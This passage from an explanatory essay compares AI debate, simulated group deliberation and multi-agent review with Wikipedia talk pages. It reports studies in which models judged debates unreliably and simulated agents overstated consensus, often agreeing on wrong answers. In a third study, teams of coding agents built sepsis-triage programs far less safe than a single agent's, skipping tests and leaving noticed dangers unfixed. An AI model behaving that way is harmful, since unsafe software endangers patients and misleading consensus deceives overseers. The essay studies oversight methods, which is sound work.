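Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of them still had it at the end. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges, so it also helped people who didn't already trust the scientific consensus.

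The comparison slightly understates the value of a single adviser, since a chatbot that nobody has told to mislead people should be right more than half the time. The final accuracy in the second study is also not much better than guessing between two statements. Still, a few minutes' reading did improve accuracy.

People can't judge a debate about every sentence a model writes, so a company would want models to judge as well. Carro and colleagues found that debate worked much less reliably with models as judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Current models would probably judge better than these, but debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, and the debaters have improved too.

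The harder problem for contested topics is that both studies used questions with known answers. Nobody can count how often judges are right about whether the United Nations has failed. A judge would still have to declare a winner, whereas a good article would report both views. Debate would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a source supports the "but" in Anna's sentence.

The verdict doesn't rewrite the sentence, either. If the judge decides that Ben's side won, somebody still has to choose the new wording, and neither debater has had to propose a version the other could accept. Like a talk page, a debate includes objections and replies, which ratings lack, but it doesn't press the two sides to compromise.

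### Do two copies of one model really disagree?

In both studies, one model argued both sides. Carro and colleagues had to tell the debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted toward the same position in different words. Unlike Ben, who opposes Anna's sentence because he thinks it is a smear, a model opposes it because it was instructed to.

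Assigned opposition can still be useful, as it is when a lawyer defends a client. But two copies of a model were trained on the same text. If that text didn't include the public inquiry into the flood, the copy arguing for the dam can't cite it. The copies can produce different arguments, but their mistakes aren't independent. The same problem arises when Grok reviews its own suggestions.

Carro and colleagues found some evidence of this among judges. They set up panels of seven models, gave some members a true belief about the subject and others a false one, and had them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of mixed models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion also raised the mixed panels'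 accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The researchers also gave the mixed panels' members different personal backgrounds to imitate, so we can't credit the whole improvement to using different models. But the improvement fits what Shi and colleagues found about politically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors, and a company could easily use another developer's model as the opponent. That would reduce the problem without removing it, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

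Among people, independent voting did better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments people made after reading a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people talk afterward added nothing. But those conversations lasted at most 10 minutes, whereas a talk-page argument gives people time to find a source.

### Simulated groups agree too much

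A company might go further and have models play all the participants in a discussion, to predict what people would agree on. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested this with records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao created one AI agent for each person, gave it that person's initial answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

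In the 45 groups where everyone had spoken, 51.1% of the human discussions ended with everyone giving the same answer. Simulations of those groups ended that way 85.2% of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but another way of counting that covered 98 groups gave nearly the same gaps between human and simulated discussions.

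The agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, so that the model was less likely to recognize the puzzle, the reasoning agents agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

On the original puzzle, reasoning agents gave identical answers in 91% of groups even when they couldn't see each other's messages. All those answers were correct, so the model may already have known the solution. But someone who saw only the final agreement could easily have mistaken it for the result of a good discussion.

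On contested topics, the error may go the other way. Shao also simulated five groups, 20 people in total, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the people had held theirs. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a good reason not to correct for the bias by assuming that real people would always agree less. A simulated talk page could still suggest arguments for people to consider, but it shouldn't replace a closer's finding that people reached consensus.

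### Critique within a team of agents

Models can also check each other's work without taking opposite sides. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. In one, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

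The teams' choices were generally less safe. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they had noticed outside their own part of the work.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole program. A group chat helped some models a little. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any file.

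These were cooperative teams of Claude models working mostly on programming, so the result may not hold for opposed models arguing about an article. But the difference between the reviewers and the safety lead is suggestive. A reviewer could only approve work or send it back, much as a rater on X can only accept or reject a note, while the lead could fix the problem directly.

The power to make changes wasn't enough. In another version, telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw didn't reliably close the gap either. Wikipedia also lets nearly everyone fix nearly everything, and it has the same trouble on pages that nobody watches. Nobody put Ben in charge of the United Nations article, but he removes Anna's sentence because he cares how the article describes the UN.
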